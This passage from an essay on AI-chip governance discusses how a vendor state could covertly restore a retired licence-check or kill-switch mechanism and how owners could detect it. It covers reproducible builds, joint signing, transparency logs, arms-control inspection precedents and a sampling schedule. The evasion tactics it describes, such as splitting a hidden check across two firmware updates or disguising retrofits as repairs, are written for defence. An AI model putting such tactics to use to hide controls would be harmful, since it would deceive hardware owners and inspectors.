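The zero-knowledge method carries over less well. It can show that two objects are alike without revealing what they are, but B can already take its chips apart. It also needs a reference that everyone accepts. For warheads, inspectors might pick the reference from a missile on active duty, where a fake would be useless to its owner. Chips have no equivalent, because all chips made from a compromised set of masks would match one another.

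Comparing chips with each other can still help detect chips made from a second set of masks, and infrared imaging would make this quick. Inspectors could look for chips whose memory blocks or general layout differ from the rest. At ten minutes per chip, checking 299 chips would take about 50 hours. Inspectors would miss a second version that differed by only a few cells.

Warhead inspectors also have a simpler question to answer. A device can detect plutonium and turn on a green light, but no existing device can confirm that a chip has no circuit able to stop it on command. Someone has to understand the design well enough to reach that conclusion, and an information barrier can't do that for them.

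### Proposals for AI chips

The missing step is checking whether a scan of a chip's layout matches its hardware description, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. A solution would let reviewers read the description and then confirm that the silicon contains nothing else. They believe there are plausible ways to overcome every obstacle they identified, including hidden hardware backdoors, but they expect a chip's built-in security features, like network taps and sensors, to be open to evasion for now. They also warn that insecure AI chips may have to be replaced.

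Scher and Thiergart, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, proposed having experts check a sample of chips. This check would also need the design. They caution that the vast majority of the methods they survey for verifying AI agreements in general need years of research first, but argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. B already has physical access to its own chips, so A could help most by providing access to the design.

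A might agree to let B's and C's engineers read the code for start-up, firmware loading, power and clock control in a guarded room, without taking copies, while keeping its arithmetic circuits secret. A control that stops the chip would most likely be in the parts they read. A control hidden among the arithmetic circuits could still corrupt results or slow the work down, and the engineers would not see it.

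Full disclosure is more realistic for a separate guarantee processor, which Petrie and Aarne already want to be open source. If its designers used a 28 nm process and left out the lookalike cells, one microscope could image a 10 mm² chip in about 16 days. Inspectors could then check the processor against its published design before it went into service, and B would know in advance exactly what a technician would have to remove.

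## Preventing the mechanism's return

Once the chips in B reject A's old keys, A has three ways to bring the mechanism back. It could add a new licence check through a firmware update, fit new governing hardware when chips go in for repair, or build a control into its next generation of chips and wait for B to buy them. The firmware update is the cheapest and quickest, because one file can reach all 100,000 chips in a night.

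### Why the vendor keeps a key

Owners can't avoid this risk by refusing updates, because all firmware has flaws and an unpatched chip becomes easier for criminals and foreign spies to break into. The owners now hold the keys that approve firmware, but the chips' designer is probably the only company that can write good patches quickly. It will need a new signing key, separate from the ones A destroyed, so that owners can tell its patches from forgeries.

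One safeguard is joint approval, in which a chip installs a release m only if both signatures are valid:

Verify(pk_vendor, m, s₁) and Verify(pk_owner, m, s₂)

The vendor then can't install anything without the owner's approval, and a thief with only one of the keys can't install anything at all. Joint approval fails if the owner signs a harmful patch by mistake, which is likely if the owner can't read the code and badly wants the fix. Joint approval also gives A some leverage, because A's government could leave B's chips unpatched by forbidding the vendor to sign. An owner who fears this more than key theft could have the chips check only the owner's signature, and check the vendor's signature itself before signing.

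### Checking each release

Before signing, the owner should check whether the file matches the vendor's published source code. Compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different files, because the tools insert details such as the date. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone with the source and the right tools gets an identical file. Two independent laboratories can each build the release and compare its hash with that of the vendor's file, excluding the signature from the comparison.

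Building the software a second time from its source and comparing the two files catches code that somebody adds after the source is finished. In 2020, attackers broke into the system that the American company SolarWinds used to build its network software and inserted a backdoor. The company signed the result, and about 18,000 customers installed it. Reading the source would not have revealed the backdoor, but a second build on a clean machine would have produced a different file.

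A reproducible build does not reveal anything hidden in the published files. In 2024, a contributor who had spent about two years gaining the trust of the project behind xz, a widely used compression tool, hid a backdoor in its official release. Rebuilding the program from that release reproduced the backdoor. An engineer at Microsoft discovered it only because logins on his machine took half a second too long. The vendor could also hide a licence check in an encrypted section or an unexplained table of numbers, or supply a compiler that adds the check to every copy. The owners should therefore insist on readable source for the whole release and on a public compiler. Reviewers could then concentrate on the lines that changed since the last release.

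The vendor might also send one data centre a different file from everyone else. A public log of every signed release guards against this if owners refuse any file that is not in it. The log's operator hashes each entry, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one value is left. Changing an old entry would change that value, so owners can compare values to check that they are all seeing the same log. Proving that a release is in a log of 1,000 releases takes about ten hashes.

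The web already uses logs like this. Browsers rely on certificates, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for a website's public key. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities enter their certificates in public logs, and since 2018 Google's Chrome browser has rejected new certificates that are missing from the logs. In September 2015, Google discovered through the logs that Symantec, then a large authority, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission.

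However, a log is useful only if somebody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's DNS service. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them until September 2025. A log of chip firmware would have far fewer entries, but B would still need to pay people to read them.

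The owner could hold each release for 30 days before signing it, which would give the reviewers time to work and stop A from rushing a new control onto the chips during a crisis. But if the patch is public during the wait, criminals can compare it with the old version to find the flaw it fixes. The vendor could avoid this by giving the patch to the reviewers in confidence and publishing only its hash until the 30 days are up. Urgent patches could be held for at most two days, with a full review afterwards. Waiting would not expose a licence check designed to start a year later, unless a reviewer recognised it in the code.

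### Repairs and new chips

Governed hardware could return through ordinary maintenance. If 5 per cent of the chips fail each year and the vendor replaces them, the share replaced after five years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. A could then have governed parts in nearly 23,000 positions without breaking into any buildings. The US Air Force may similarly restore its converted B-52Hs during planned maintenance.

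A could add a mechanism to existing chips without waiting for them to fail. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then retrofit it. They also describe adding a secondary processor beside a chip to report its location. Either change would require handling every server, so the owners would notice unless A presented the work as a repair or a free upgrade. The owners should use their own technicians and treat each replacement part as a new type, testing and photographing samples before fitting any.

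Putting the mechanism in a new generation of chips is the slowest way to bring it back, but the hardest for B to prevent. Retiring the old mechanism does not limit what A builds next, and Foster's planned licensing law would require a control in new chips. B can examine samples of each new model before placing a large order and refuse to buy. If no other supplier makes comparable chips, though, B may have to accept the control even after finding it.

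### How arms control watched for a return

The INF Treaty also had to cover new production, because both countries kept making missiles it allowed. At Votkinsk, the Soviet Union still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. From July 1988, the United States stationed up to 30 inspectors there. Harahan describes how they watched the plant's exits day and night and patrolled its 4.7-kilometre perimeter, though they could not go inside. They weighed and measured shipments large enough to hold an SS-20 stage, and up to eight times a year they could look inside a missile's canister. They also had the right to X-ray the canisters, which would distinguish the two missiles because the SS-25's second stage was 20 centimetres longer.

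Soviet inspectors had matching rights at Magna, Utah, where a factory had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week, and the inspectors used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to check loads that might contain a banned stage.

The X-ray machine at Votkinsk caused a serious dispute. On 1 March 1990 the Americans asked to scan a railcar, but the Soviets said the two sides had not yet settled how to operate the machine. The railcar stayed in the American compound until 9 March, when the Soviets took it out without a scan. They did open the canister for the inspectors, but two more railcars left unscanned the same day. The American secretary of state protested, both governments sent experts, and the machine was working by the end of the month. Chip inspectors could avoid a similar dispute by agreeing on their test equipment and trying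 it out before retirement begins.

Each country could also inspect the other's current and former missile sites at short notice. The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, published by the US State Department, allowed 20 inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Inspectors named the site only after they had arrived in the country. The host then had one hour to stop missiles from leaving the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there.

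At former SS-20 bases that held SS-25s, inspectors could measure the neutrons coming through each canister. The SS-25 carried one warhead and the SS-20 carried three, so their readings differed. If a reading was more than 50 per cent away from the reference value, the host had to open the canister. Inspectors could also choose one canister to be opened regardless of the readings. Over 13 years the two sides carried out 1,391 inspections of all kinds, according to the Acronym Institute.

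Watching a factory gate would be less useful for chips. It would help inspectors count them, but a chip with a hidden control can be the same size and weight as one without.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer match because it covers plants that stay in use. In exceptional cases, a state can convert a chemical weapons plant to peaceful work instead of destroying it. The converted plant must be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than an ordinary civilian one. For ten years after the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) certifies the conversion, inspectors can enter at any time, see every area and piece of equipment, and take samples to test for banned chemicals. The state must also report each year on the plant's activities. After the ten years, the OPCW's Executive Council decides which checks should continue.

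A chip agreement could borrow the convention's standard by requiring that a retired chip be no easier to govern than a similar chip that never had the mechanism. Inspectors could test this by giving engineers one of each and comparing how long they take to add a control. But the standard would be weak if ordinary chips were easy to govern through an update.

### When the agreement itself ends

The INF Treaty had no expiry date, but its inspections expired at midnight on 31 May 2001, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.-Russia Sign Agreement To End Medium-Range Missile Inspections* (2000) and the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under a different treaty, START, while Russia did not use its matching right in the United States, according to the Arms Control Association. The missile ban continued for another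 18 years without the INF inspections.

American intelligence believes that Russia used that period to develop a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the work began in secret, probably by the mid-2000s. Russia denied that the missile broke the treaty and said that it had flown less than 480 kilometres at its maximum range. The United States gave the required six months' notice in February 2019, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August.

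Continuing the inspections might not have exposed the missile, although the dates could suggest otherwise. The short-notice visits covered only declared sites, and the monitors at Votkinsk had no right to examine vehicles too small to hold an SS-20 stage, so a cruise missile could have passed them in a smaller vehicle.

The way Russia allegedly tested the missile is a more useful warning for chips. According to the American account, Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Neither test alone showed that Russia had a banned weapon, but together they let it develop a mobile missile with a banned range. A could split a licence check across two updates in the same way. One update might add a counter of running hours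 for maintenance, and another might let the chip shut down when a stored value passes a limit. Reviewers who read only the latest changes could approve both, so they should also review the complete firmware once a year.

The INF Treaty also shows that physical changes to hardware can outlast the treaty that required them. The missiles destroyed by 1991 are still gone, but the promise not to build new ones lasted only until a party withdrew. In the chip example, if A withdraws, the shredded guarantee processors stay shredded and the chips still reject A's old keys. But B loses A's promises to publish source code and to leave controls out of new products, along with any right it had to inspect A's factories.

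The vendor could respond to a breakdown by withholding patches. This would harm B more slowly than withholding licences, since an unpatched chip keeps running. To prepare for this, B should have its own copies of the source code, build tools and release log, and engineers who can write at least simple patches.

### A schedule for the 100,000 chips

B's owners can open their own racks on any day, so most inspections need no permission from A. State C has little reason to join these inspections, since a returning mechanism would restrict B, but C would want a similar schedule for its own chips. The intervals below are untested suggestions.

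| When | What inspectors check | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Every firmware release | Rebuild the file from source, read the changes and confirm the log entry | All releases |
| Every three months for three years, then once a year | Compare the firmware with the log, and check seals and disconnected parts | 299 random chips across the twelve sites |
| Once a year | Offer the chips the test files that A signed before destroying its keys | All 100,000 |
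| Each new type of replacement part | Compare it with the converted type and examine the silicon | A few parts, before any go into service |

If A restored the mechanism on 250 chips, one round of testing 299 chips would have about a 53 per cent chance of finding at least one. Four rounds in a year would raise this to 95 per cent, as long as the mechanism stayed in place all year and the test could detect it. At half an hour per chip and $100 an hour, the four rounds would cost about $60,000 in labour. The yearly test with A's old files costs even less, but it would miss a mechanism that used a new key.

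Any of these events should trigger a special inspection:

- A chip is running firmware that is not in the log, or a release does not match its source.
- Inspectors find a broken seal or a part that nobody recorded.
- Chips at several sites stop or slow down at about the same time without an obvious cause.
- A chip tries to contact an address that its work does not require.
- An employee of the vendor or a data centre reports a hidden control. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claim.
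- A announces that it will withdraw, or passes a law requiring controls on chips already sold.

The owners should then stop all updates, disconnect the suspect chips from the network and keep them powered, because switching them off could erase the evidence. Inspectors would copy the chips' memory, draw a larger sample and take a few chips apart. If the agreement gave B access to the vendor's build and signing site, a team should go there within a day.

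The date for ending routine inspections could depend on activity as well as time. Under the INF Treaty, plant monitoring would have ended early if, after the second year, neither side had assembled a missile with a stage resembling a banned one for 12 consecutive months. For chips, the parties could end routine inspections after 12 months with no new firmware or replacement parts, followed by one inspection round that found no problems. The owners would first have to remove the vendor's key so that a later patch could not bring the mechanism back. If the chips lose their value over about four years, routine inspections might end well before the ten years that the Chemical Weapons Convention sets for a converted plant. Inspections of new models would have to continue for as long as B bought chips from A.
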